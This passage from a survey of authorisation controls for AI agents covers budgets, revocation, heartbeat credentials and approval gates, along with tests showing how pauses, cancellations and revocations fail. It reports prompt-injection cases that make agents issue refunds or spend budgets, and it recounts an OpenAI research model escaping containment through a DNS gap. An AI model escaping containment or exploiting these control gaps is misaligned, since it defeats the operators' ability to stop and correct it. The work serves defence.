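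Ye and Tan apply this rule to "contracts" that set an agent's task, budget and deadline. An agent can issue subcontracts to other agents, but only out of its own budget. It normally keeps 10 to 15% in reserve, and any budget left when an agent finishes returns to a common pool. In 50 trials with researcher, analyst and report-writer agents, the shares never added up to more than the total budget.

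That result concerns the amounts allocated, but an agent can still use more than its share. In one trial, an agent allocated 40,000 model tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor acts between calls and receives a call's token count only when the call ends, so it can block the next call but cannot prevent an overrun in the current one.

Tight budgets may also reduce performance. In a separate test on 70 programming problems, Ye and Tan's limits cut token use by 90%, while the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. With so few problems, the fall could be due to chance.

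*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that splits budgets of model tokens, tool calls and dollars whenever one agent (the parent) hands work to another (the child). A child cannot have an unlimited budget in a unit that is limited for its parent. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 500 dollars could give a child −100 dollars and end up with 500 − (−100) = 600. Version 0.0.4 fixed this. A standard would therefore have to exclude negative amounts explicitly, and a conformance test should try them.

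Software can also overcount a budget when several agents' work is combined. Suppose two agents each pass a reviewer a reference to the same 100-dollar allowance. The reviewer has 100 dollars, but software that adds up the incoming references would record 200. Zhu and Wang avoid this by giving every portion of the budget its own identity and a single owner.

### Copied and replaced agents

Software is easy to copy, and a copy may inherit the original's budget. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider agents that edit their own code, run several versions of themselves and restore old ones. If an agent with a budget of 100 units creates two successors that each inherit the full budget, the pair can spend 200. Each successor stays within its own budget, so checking them separately doesn't reveal that together they can exceed the original 100.

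Zhu and Wang propose to conserve authority by keeping it in a ledger outside the agents. When an agent forks, the ledger retires the original and divides its unspent allowance among the copies in one indivisible step. The ledger also replaces an old version with a new one in a single step, so that a crash halfway through cannot leave both able to spend. A restored version gets a new identity and no refund. If A restores its purchasing agent on Thursday from Monday's backup, the agent must not get Monday's 2,000 dollars back.

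A prototype made the intended decision in all 32 of the researchers' test cases. The proposal assumes complete mediation and a ledger that records every copy.

### Which units could be standard

| Unit | Who can count it | What two companies may count differently |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Any component that the calls pass through | Failed and repeated calls, or one call that does the work of fifty |
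| Model tokens | The model's provider | The same text, because tokenizers divide it differently |
| Money | The seller, the payer and the payment service | Currency, tax, refunds and the moment when a payment counts |
| Computation | Whoever runs the hardware | A second of processing, which does more work on a faster chip |

Money is the most practical unit for purchases that involve several companies, because they already keep accounts in it. It is less stable as a limit on a model's work. Khan points out that Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal rate for reused text it has cached, and that providers can change their prices or tokenizers. A limit in model tokens is useful with one model, but it must specify the tokenizer before another company can apply it. Customers of a hosted model usually cannot measure its computation, so they depend on the operator's figures unless the chips enforce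 a limit. Calls are the easiest unit to count, if the standard defines which operations qualify as calls and whether failed ones are included.

Any conversion between these units soon becomes inaccurate, so Zhu and Wang's budget protocol keeps a separate balance for each unit and requires separate authorisation for exchanges between balances.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a draft that covers part of this. Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, define two header fields that a web service can add to its responses:

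```
RateLimit-Policy: "hourly";q=1000;w=3600
RateLimit: "hourly";r=120;t=900
```

The first line sets a quota of 1,000 requests per 3,600-second window. The second shows that the client has 120 requests available for the next 900 seconds. The draft defines units for requests, bytes of content and simultaneous requests, but not for money or model tokens. It would create a public registry for other units. Each service decides whether a given request uses up quota, so the draft only partly defines what "requests" means.

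A service uses these fields only to advertise its own limits. The draft excludes authorisation from its scope, and clients must not treat the remaining quota as a guarantee of service. A could use the fields to slow its agent down before C starts refusing calls, but not to tell C to stop at 2,000 dollars.

The draft is also unfinished. In *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, Pardue found the design of revision 10 sound but rated the document "Not Ready", mainly because of many small problems. Revision 11 followed in May 2026, still as a working-group draft, and expires on 24 November.

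A proposal for limits set by the customer is at an earlier stage. *The Budget HTTP Authentication Scheme and 427 Budget Required Status Code* (McGraw, 2026), a single-author draft, addressed software that uses paid services on someone else's behalf. Within three months, by September, McGraw had renamed the draft *The Delegation HTTP Authentication Scheme for Request-Bound Authority* (2026) and extended it to requests that disclose or change data.

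### What a quota cannot prevent

A quota limits how much harm an agent can do, but not what kind. Within A's limit, a manipulated agent can still spend 2,000 dollars on gift cards for an attacker. A limit of ten emails an hour still allows one email that contains the customer list, and deleting a database may take a single call. Zhang therefore writes that "a budget does not authorize the operation it measures", and makes the budget one of six conditions that must all hold for an action.

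An attacker can also use a quota to block legitimate work, by planting an instruction that makes the agent repeat a useless paid search until its allowance runs out. Separate budgets for each task would limit the damage to one task, but like the small shares in Khan's experiment, they could leave an agent without enough money for a legitimate call while other budgets go unspent.

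## Revocation: withdrawing authority already given

A quota caps what a manipulated agent can spend but leaves its authority in place. A's authorisation for B's agent expires on Friday at 18:00. If A discovers at noon that day that a planted instruction is steering the agent, the agent can keep paying from A's account for another six hours unless A revokes the authorisation, which means withdrawing it before it expires. C carries out the payments, so the revocation has no effect until C's software receives it and refuses the next payment.

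### Expiry, suspension and stopping a task

A credential expires at a time its issuer chose in advance, so expiry needs no message but cannot respond to events. Suspension can respond to events, but it is temporary, and the same credential works again when the suspension is lifted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that an organisation can withdraw an agent's authority without deleting the record of what it did. An organisation also has more reasons to withdraw authority from an agent than from a departing employee, including the end of a task, a leaked credential, a new model or prompt, poisoned memory and an unusual pattern of calls.

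Stopping a task ends a program's work but leaves its credentials valid, so a helper that holds one can carry on. Revocation makes the program's later requests fail, though the program itself keeps running. It does not recover money already paid, and *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) points out that an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after revocation.

### How a service learns of a revocation

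C cannot tell by examining a credential whether it has been revoked since it was issued, even if its signature and expiry date are valid (*Provable Authority*, 2026). To find out, C needs a live answer or a signed statement of the credential's status that is recent enough for the risk involved.

| Method | What changes on revocation | Who must be online | How long the credential may still work |
|---|---|---|---|
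| Short lifetime | The issuer stops renewing the credential | The holder and the issuer, at each renewal | Until it expires |
| Revocation list | The issuer adds the credential's number to a signed list | C and the list's server, at each download | Until C's next download |
| Status list | The issuer changes the credential's entry in a published list | C and the list's server, at each download | Until C's next download |
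| Asking the issuer | The issuer answers that the credential is inactive | C and the issuer, at every use | Almost no time |
| Pushed signal | The issuer sends C a signed notice | The issuer and C, when the notice goes out | Until C receives and applies the notice |
| Heartbeat | The parent agent stops signing heartbeats | The parent and the holder, throughout | Until the last heartbeat is too old |

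Short lifetimes are the simplest method, because C needs only a clock. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, puts the usual lifetime at 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth access tokens and 5 to 15 minutes for short-lived certificates. Shorter lifetimes mean more work for the issuer. A thousand agents need about 17 renewals a minute with one-hour tokens and 200 with five-minute tokens.

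A revocation list names only the credentials that the issuer has withdrawn, so it grows with each revocation. The Bitstring Status List, a recommendation of the web standards body W3C, instead gives every credential a numbered position in a string of bits. C downloads the string and checks the bit at the credential's position. The format distinguishes revocation, which is permanent, from suspension, which the issuer can lift. With either list, C can check credentials offline, but its copy goes out of date.

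In OAuth introspection, C sends the token to the authorisation server that issued it, and the server replies whether the token is active. This gives C the most current answer, but every payment then depends on the server, whose operator also learns where and when the agent uses the token.

Pushed signals avoid a query at each use. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one organisation sends signed security events to another, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines specific events such as "session-revoked". The receiver can accept events as they arrive or collect them by polling.

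Since 2013, OAuth has had a standard request, RFC 7009, that a program sends to the authorisation server to invalidate a particular token. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) notes that the standard acknowledges that the invalidation may reach some services later than others. A proposed extension, Global Token Revocation, would withdraw all of a user's tokens with one request. It distinguishes accepting the request from completing the revocation, and includes an optional notice of completion. Version 06, dated 25 February 2026, was still an individual draft, and such drafts lapse after six months unless renewed.

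Tokens that agents can narrow without a server are harder to revoke selectively. If B's agent adds a caveat to its macaroon and passes it to a helper, neither A nor C learns that the helper exists. C can reject everything derived from the original macaroon, but that cuts off B's agent too. Parakhin notes that in 2025 the OpenID Foundation described revocation across such chains as "largely unsolved".

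### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

Deochake designed a credential for agents that create many sub-agents. A parent agent signs a short message, the heartbeat, at regular intervals. Each heartbeat contains the number of the current interval,

*epoch* = ⌊*t*/*Δ*⌋,

where *t* is the time, *Δ* is the length of an interval and the brackets mean rounding down. A child agent attaches the latest heartbeat to its request. It then signs the heartbeat together with a random value from the service, so that nobody can reuse the request. The service checks both signatures, confirms that the child belongs to this parent and rejects the request if the heartbeat is too old. It needs a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, but no connection to the issuer.

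To revoke the children's authority, the operator stops the parent. If the service accepts heartbeats up to *W* seconds old and the clocks differ by at most *ε*, the children lose access within

*W* + *Δ* + *ε*

seconds. With heartbeats every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30, this comes to 40 seconds plus any clock error. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

He also tested the design with five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. After he stopped their parent, agents with one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. Agents with heartbeat credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. In a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, all 48 descendants lost access within 16 seconds. The paper's claimed 90-fold improvement over OAuth compares 40 seconds with the lifetime of a one-hour token that nobody checks with the issuer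 before it expires. A service that checked at each use would have refused the first call after the parent was stopped, provided it could reach the issuer.

The guarantee depends on the service's clock. If the clock runs 30 seconds slow, the 40 seconds become 70, and if it runs fast, the service rejects legitimate agents. Anyone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can keep producing heartbeats until someone tells every service to stop accepting that key, which again requires a network.

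Revoking one child is also less secure than revoking them all. Deochake proposes that the parent withhold heartbeats from that child, but all children of a parent use the same heartbeat. A cut-off child could therefore continue if a sibling passed it a copy.

### How many actions get through

An agent can do far more than a person before a revocation takes effect. Parakhin derived upper limits on how many actions an agent can take after revocation. The agent's speed, *v*, is measured in actions per tick, the simulation's unit of time.

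- If the issuer pushes a notice that takes *d* ticks to arrive, the agent can take at most *v* × *d* actions in the meantime.
- If the credential simply expires after *T* ticks, the worst case is a revocation just after the issuer has renewed it. The agent can then take *v* × *T* actions.
- If the credential is good for *n* uses and the agent has made *k* of them when the issuer revokes it, *n* − *k* remain. The agent must then ask for a new credential, and the issuer refuses. The agent can take at most *n* actions, however fast it works.

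Parakhin simulated an agent that takes 100 actions per tick. He also included a service that checks the credential's status every *c* ticks.

| Method | Limit | Values | Late actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed notice | *v* × *d* | *d* = 5 | 500 |
| Periodic check | *v* × (*d* + *c*) | *d* = 1, *c* = 23 | 2,400 |
| Expiry | *v* × *T* | *T* = 60 | 6,000 |
| Counted uses | *n* | *n* = 50 | 50 |

The periodic check assumes a shorter network delay than the pushed notice. With the same delay of five ticks, the periodic check's limit would be 2,800. The simulated agent worked at a constant speed, so the results had to match the formulas. They confirm the arithmetic but do not measure real services.

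Limiting the number of uses helps most with fast agents. An agent that takes 100 actions per tick exhausts a 50-use credential in half a tick. An agent that acts once every ten ticks would take 500 ticks to exhaust it, whereas a credential that expired after 60 ticks would allow that agent only six actions. If a credential is limited to *n* uses and expires after *T* ticks, an agent taking *v* actions per tick gets at most the smaller of *n* and *v* × *T* actions. In Parakhin's simulation of ten slower agents at a bank, credentials good for 60 uses allowed an average of 32.3 actions after revocation. Expiry allowed 29.9, partly because the credentials had only 20 ticks left, and pushed notices allowed 14.9.

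The limit of *n* applies to each credential separately, so ten helpers with 50 uses each can take 500 late actions in total. As with single-use authorisations, the services that accept a credential must share one count. The limit restricts the number of actions but not their harm, as Parakhin acknowledges, since an attacker could choose the 50 most damaging ones.

With a low limit, the agent has to contact the issuer regularly. One action in 50 requires a renewal when *n* = 50, and one in ten when *n* = 10. If the issuer is down, even a legitimate agent stops once it has used up its allowance.

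### Received but not yet applied

The limit for pushed notices assumes that C applies a revocation as soon as it arrives. In a large service, one component may receive security events while many gateways, each with its own stored copy of the permissions, let calls through or block them. Liu and colleagues divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender places a notice in its queue.
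3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway applies it and confirms this.
6. No further effects occur during a set period.

The researchers built a system of 16 cloud machines with two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of the 225 test calls went to its gateways, which let them all through. Each call changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call. About half the calls got through because half the gateways were cut off, so the proportion doesn't measure how often such faults occur.

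An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, also an older model, then worked through ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. When revocation reached the gateways, all 31 of the agent's further calls failed. When revocation did not reach them, 344 calls went through and made 145 changes. The agent completed few of its tasks in either condition, so the experiment is better evidence about calls made after revocation than about useful work.

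Liu and colleagues also prove that records from the first four stages alone cannot show whether a revocation has worked, because they are identical whether or not the last connection has failed. Their monitor therefore reports completion only when every listed gateway has confirmed the revocation and separate records show no later effects. It cannot confirm revocation at a gateway missing from the list. Polling is not an automatic backup, because the sender stops holding a pushed notice for collection once the receiver has acknowledged it.

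### An agent with two grantors

Before a revocation can reach the right gateways, somebody has to decide which agents it affects. Suppose A's purchasing and facilities departments each authorise the same ordering agent, which in turn authorises a booking agent at B. If purchasing withdraws its grant, both agents should keep working for facilities, so revoking the ordering agent and any agents authorised through it would disrupt legitimate work. If only purchasing had authorised the ordering agent, both agents should lose their authority, but a revocation confined to A's systems would miss the booking agent at B.

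Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose authority when one grant ends. Let *G* be the network of grants, and let reach(*G*) be all agents that can trace at least one unbroken chain of grants back to a trusted source. If someone withdraws the grant *e*, the agents that lose their authority are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

meaning those in the first set but not in the second. Software can compute this by tracing the network once with the grant and once without it. VERA also adds signatures to the grants, so that another company can verify the result without asking a central server.

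The researchers ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 320 of the withdrawals, a shared agent still had another grantor. VERA kept the agent working in all 320, whereas revoking the whole branch stopped it every time. Revocation confined to one organisation left some agents active in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed an organisational boundary. These results follow largely from how the researchers defined correctness, because they designed the workflows and judged the outcomes by their own rule.

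If both departments withdraw their grants at once, software that checks each withdrawal separately revokes nothing, because each check still counts the other grant. The software has to remove both grants from the network before tracing it again. Across 39,991 sets of withdrawals in randomly generated networks, checking each withdrawal separately missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

VERA covers only arrangements in which approval from any one grantor is enough. It does not cover the case where A requires both departments to approve, in which one withdrawal should end the ordering agent's authority. VERA also leaves it to other systems to deliver revocations.

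### Messages and payments already on their way

Even after every affected agent has lost its authority, work that an agent did earlier may still take effect. Suppose B's agent puts a payment message in C's queue just before A revokes the agent's token. B stops the agent and confirms having done so. The message is still in the queue, and the program that processes it may not check the token again.

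Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a procedure to establish that a withdrawn grant can no longer cause new effects at the services it covers. They call this condition root-scoped quiescence, where the root is the original grant.

1. The issuer makes a "cut" by permanently retiring the current version of the grant. Nobody can now delegate or extend authority under it.
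2. Each service that could produce an effect installs a "fence", a recorded point after which it refuses actions under the retired grant.
3. Each service accounts for the actions it accepted before the fence, and for every message it sent or received under the grant.
4. A verifier combines these records and returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

The record of messages matters because two services can each report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. If a record is missing, the verdict is "indeterminate", and waiting longer never changes it to "quiescent". A payment that C accepted before its fence remains valid, and reversing it would require a refund.

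This step is harder when an agent holds grants from more than one department. If the ordering agent began a purchase under the purchasing department's grant and that grant is then revoked, the agent may finish the purchase for facilities only after obtaining new authorisation under the facilities grant. Otherwise, the revoked grant would still have effects because the agent holds another one.

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 scenarios on a local system, with harmless records in place of payments, and all 17 ended as expected. When they only cancelled the task, the late effect went through in both cases. It also went through when they made the cut but installed no fence. With both the cut and the fence in place, the receiving component refused the effect, including after a restart and when a process tried to use outdated information. The comparison is good evidence that the fence blocks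 the effect, but no outside payment service or seller took part. The result would be indeterminate with a service that offers no fence or reliable record.

Copies of an agent may also be offline when A revokes their authority. Zhu and Wang's design for self-modifying agents requires the ledger to reject such a copy's next protected action if its authority still derives from the revoked grant. Restoring an old backup must not restore that authority either.

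### When the issuer is unreachable

If C cannot reach the issuer, it cannot check whether A has revoked the token. C can fail open and accept the payment, but then an attacker who interrupts the connection can keep using a stolen token after A revokes it. If C instead fails closed and refuses the payment, the attacker can stop A's legitimate agents by cutting the connection.

Deochake favours failing closed where a rogue agent could cause irreversible harm. He writes that OAuth introspection fails open when the server is unreachable, but a service can configure its response either way. With his recommended settings, legitimate agents stop about 40 seconds after heartbeats stop arriving. Brief faults have much less effect. In a simulation where the network lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Operators can add a grace period, but each extra interval lets agents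 keep operating for another ten seconds after a revocation.

Liu and colleagues compared several methods in a model with 1,000 gateways, a fifth of which could not receive revocations by the usual route. Checking with the issuer at every use, and refusing the call if the issuer did not answer, reduced availability for legitimate work by 20%. Pushing notices to the gateways, with a second delivery route and a readable log, did not reduce availability and used about eight messages per gateway instead of 600. It still let through an average of 0.877 late calls per gateway. When half of the gateways were affected, messages rose to 9.5 per gateway, above the researchers' limit of 8.1.

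A signed status with a maximum age is a compromise. C continues to accept the token while its last status is recent enough, then fails closed. *Provable Authority* recommends setting the maximum age according to the transaction's risk and other factors, such as the source of the information. C might accept an hour-old status for reading a balance but require one less than a minute old for a payment. A short outage would then stop payments but not balance reads. Even with a one-minute limit, an agent that makes two payments a second could make up to 120 payments after a revocation.

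### Who could abuse the power to revoke

Anyone who can revoke an agent's authority can also stop its legitimate work. A dishonest supplier might try to shut down a competitor's purchasing agent just before a bid is due. RFC 7009 reduces this risk by requiring the authorisation server to check that the token belongs to the program asking to revoke it. VERA accepts a revocation only if the organisation that made the grant has signed it, and in tests it rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers. Neither check helps if an attacker steals the credentials of someone entitled to revoke. Global Token Revocation would make such a theft more damaging, since one request could invalidate every token a user has.

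Automatic revocation can also cut off a legitimate agent. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a gateway that offered attackers a bait credential and revoked the access of any agent that used it. The gateway caught three attacking agents 39 to 59 seconds after serving the bait and refused their next 58 requests. Each agent had its own signed identity, so the others kept their access. In another trial, however, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the bait, used it instead and lost its access. An attacker who recognised the bait could make a company's agent lose access in the same way by planting the bait in a document the agent was likely to read.

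Suspension is a safer automatic response when the evidence is weak, because an authorised person can lift it after checking the alarm. It can still do harm if a deadline passes before it is lifted. The grantor can also misuse revocation. If A lets B's agent order goods and then revokes the agent's authority before paying, B may have to pay for them. A signed record of what each service accepted before the revocation would help B show that A had authorised the order.

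## Approval, pause and stop

Revoking or suspending an agent's authority stops everything it does under that grant. Companies often want something narrower, such as holding one order until a manager reviews it or ending one job that has gone wrong. Agent frameworks, the software libraries for building agents and their hosts, have controls for this. An approval request pauses the agent until a person decides, which is how a host can carry out an "escalate" verdict. A cancellation ends a run (one execution of the agent on a task), and a timeout ends it after a set period. How useful these controls are depends on what can still happen after they are used.

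### Four promises

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out four promises that such controls appear to make:

1. While a decision is pending, no action that depends on approval happens.
2. A rejected action never happens.
3. An approved action happens at most once, even if the run stops and resumes.
4. Once the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, no further action from that run takes effect.

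An action counts as having happened at its commit point, after which the tool can no longer undo it on its own. For an email, this is when the tool hands it over for delivery, and for a payment, when it sends the request that collects the money. Preparing a payment while the manager is still deciding therefore breaks no promise. All four promises are safety properties, so a system that leaves an order waiting forever still keeps them.

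Framework vendors do not publish these promises as a specification, so Khan infers them from the names of the controls, the documentation and practitioners' guides. For example, LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", and the graph is the whole workflow. Khan describes a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves it to the maintainers to say which cases are bugs.

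### Tests of six frameworks

Khan tested six open-source frameworks, and none met all the guarantees that applied to it. The tests needed no language model because they examined how a framework handles a set of tool calls, regardless of how those calls were chosen. Each test was a minimal workflow of ordinary functions that wrote a line to a log when an effect would have happened. The log showed whether the effect came before or after the decision, and how many times it occurred. Every result was the same in at least three computing environments.

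In the table, "yes" means that the unwanted action happened.

| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Action repeated after resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
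| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | After the deadline, but before the framework reported it |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The actions repeat because LangGraph resumes by running the paused step again from the beginning. If the step emails a supplier and then asks for approval, the supplier gets two emails. The three frameworks without this fault keep a record of completed work.

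Whether a cancellation works depends on how the developer wrote the tool. Python can interrupt a tool that regularly hands back control, but not one that is busy on a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest). JavaScript could not interrupt a tool that regularly hands back control, or its equivalent in LangGraph.js. An operator who presses "cancel" usually cannot see which kind of tool is running.

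The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. OpenAI's framework does not allow its own timeout to be set on a tool that it could not interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the tool had finished, which kept the caller waiting past the deadline. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. These differences show that the faults are avoidable.

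### How a parallel action gets past the pause

Suppose A's agent decides in one step to pay a seller 600 dollars, which needs a manager's approval, and to email the seller that the money is on its way. The framework runs the two actions on parallel branches. The approval request pauses the payment branch, but the email still goes out. If the manager then rejects the payment, the seller already has a false confirmation. All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action have this fault. They represent only four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is a version of LangGraph.

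To find out exactly when it occurs, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph. Each workflow had one approval request and one to three actions.

| Position of the action | Went ahead during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the approval request, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the approval request, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval request, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

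When an approval request arises, LangGraph finishes the current step, including any actions running in parallel, and then stops scheduling new steps. A faster reviewer could not prevent a parallel action, because it completes before the framework returns control to any program that could deliver a decision. In a test where the parallel action was a real web request, the web request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

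A framework's developers could reply that nothing required them to hold the email, since it had no approval request of its own, and that pausing every branch would also freeze harmless lookups. Khan answers that an operator who requires a person to approve a refund is not thinking about how the software schedules branches. Both positions are reasonable, but the first describes a control that holds a single action and the second describes one that holds the whole run, so a standard would need a separate name for each.

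### How often models trigger the fault

The fault matters only if models request a consequential action together with something else. Khan measured how often this happens with four models, all well behind today's, on three tasks he chose because they had produced the pattern before. Without added protection, the consequential action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened in 133 of the 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model.

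Whenever a model produced the pattern, the action went ahead. This follows almost directly from the test's design, because the workflow put the approval request on one branch and the action on the other. How often models produce the pattern is more informative, and it varies greatly with the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs.

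The pattern was rare on more realistic work. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The models often looked up several things at once, but they usually made changes one at a time. They requested a consequential action in 71 turns and never added a harmless lookup in those turns. GPT-4o combined two or more changes in 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential action, and Claude never did.

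Khan therefore calls the everyday fault latent. Models' usual behaviour mostly avoids it, but the framework has no mechanism to stop a model that behaves differently. He also collected 13 public fault reports about repeated actions, failed cancellations and confused approval requests, but none describes an action that went ahead while a person was deciding. An attacker can cause the fault deliberately. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and the three other models tested did so in 26 of 300 runs in total. All 121 refunds went through during the pause.

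### A gate outside the framework

When a framework runs branches in parallel, an approval request may pause only its own branch. The other branches' actions can then wait their turn, which gives up the parallelism, or go ahead while the request is pending, which is the fault to be prevented. Alternatively, a component that the step's schedule does not control can admit each action separately. Khan built SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework, to do this.

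Each tool gets a wrapper, about 22 lines of Python, that submits an action to the gate before performing it. The submission contains an identifier for the run, a key that identifies the action, and a mark if the action needs approval. The gate works through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
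3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The wrapper performs the action only after a release. A's payment and email could still reach the gate at the same moment, but both would wait there if A had marked both as needing approval. The gate does not freeze the run, so an unmarked email would still go out. The remedy therefore depends partly on A deciding, for each tool, whether it needs approval.

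The choice of key also affects what an approval covers. The key must stay the same when a step runs again, or the gate will not recognise the repeat. A name such as "refund:order-17" stays the same but omits the amount, and the gate keeps no other record of the action's details. A key computed from all the arguments would tie the manager's approval to 600 dollars and one seller.

With the gate in place, no action got through during a pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. The gate also blocked every fault that Khan had found in the six frameworks. In 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each, although a sample this small could miss an occasional wrongful refusal.

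An "at most once" rule can result in a payment never being sent. If A's host crashes after the gate has released a payment but before the wrapper sends it, the gate will reject the second attempt as a duplicate. Somebody then has to check with C whether the payment went through.

### What the verification covers

Khan proved the four promises for a mathematical model of the gate's logic, for any number of runs and actions. A separate program examined all of the roughly 75 million reachable states of a smaller version and found no violation. To compare the model with the real code, he ran both through the same 12 million random operations, and their results never differed. This is strong testing, but it does not prove that the code matches the model. The work uncovered two errors that ordinary tests had missed, one of which could have released the same action twice.

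The guarantee still depends on complete mediation, so a single tool without a wrapper breaks it. Khan writes that finding all such tools in a real codebase is "the true integration cost". He also offers a stricter arrangement, in which Linux allows the tool's process to connect only to the gate. An email tool that someone forgot to wrap then fails with an error the first time it runs, instead of sending an unapproved email. Files and memory shared between programs need further restrictions, because an action can take effect through them without using the network.

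The wrapper fails closed if it cannot reach the gate. However, anyone who holds the secret key that authenticates the gate's decisions, including a thief, can approve anything.

### Temporal

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used durable-execution engine. Such engines record each completed step of a long process so that it can resume after a crash, and a company might hope to avoid these faults by moving its agents to one.

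Temporal did prevent repeated actions. Khan shut down the program running the workflow after it had performed an action and begun waiting for approval. A fresh copy replayed the recorded history, found the action's result there and did not perform it again. But as in the agent frameworks, the pause did not stop a parallel action from going ahead, so the rejection came too late.

Whether cancellation stopped an action depended on the tool. A tool that regularly reported to Temporal that it was still working received the cancellation and stopped, while one that sent no reports finished its action after the caller had seen the run cancelled. An action that overran its deadline also took effect after Temporal had reported the timeout. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour and never implies that waiting on one branch pauses the others, so Khan does not count the results as failures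 to do what Temporal promises. But a company that moved to Temporal to handle its approvals would still need something like the gate, which worked there without modification.

### Stopping a job across a research cluster

Cancellation is harder when the job runs on many machines and the model has found a way out of its environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

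In November, OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that model output ends no more than 35 seconds after a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November, gives the same limit. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

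The mechanism is an ordinary permission check. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains that a monitor sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. The 35 seconds arise because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is working to make the stop immediate.

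The limit counts from the decision to stop, so in September such a system, if it worked, would have saved the two and a half hours but not the time before the alert. The limit also covers only model output, which is the first part of an action. A command that the model issued just before the halt may still be running on another machine, and Khan's fourth promise would require that command to have no further effect.

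### When stopping halfway is dangerous

Blocking all further effects can leave things worse than letting the agent finish. Suppose A's agent is replacing the company's supplier database, and has taken the old one offline but not yet started the new one. If A stops the agent then, every promise holds, but nobody at A can pay a supplier.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them and, where appropriate, halt them "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The Act does not define a safe state for each kind of system. As adopted in 2024, it applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A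 company therefore has to check the amended text for the date that applies to it. An agent that only orders paper would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

Cutting the power is often enough to make an industrial robot safe, but software actions seldom have such an obvious safe state. Many card payments, for example, have two phases, one that reserves the money and another that collects it. Khan recommends passing each phase through the gate separately, but if a manager approves the first and rejects the second, the reservation stays in place until somebody releases it. His gate cannot release it, and because the gate blocks everything from a cancelled run, it would also block the agent's attempt to do so. Releasing the reservation therefore requires a new run with its own authority.

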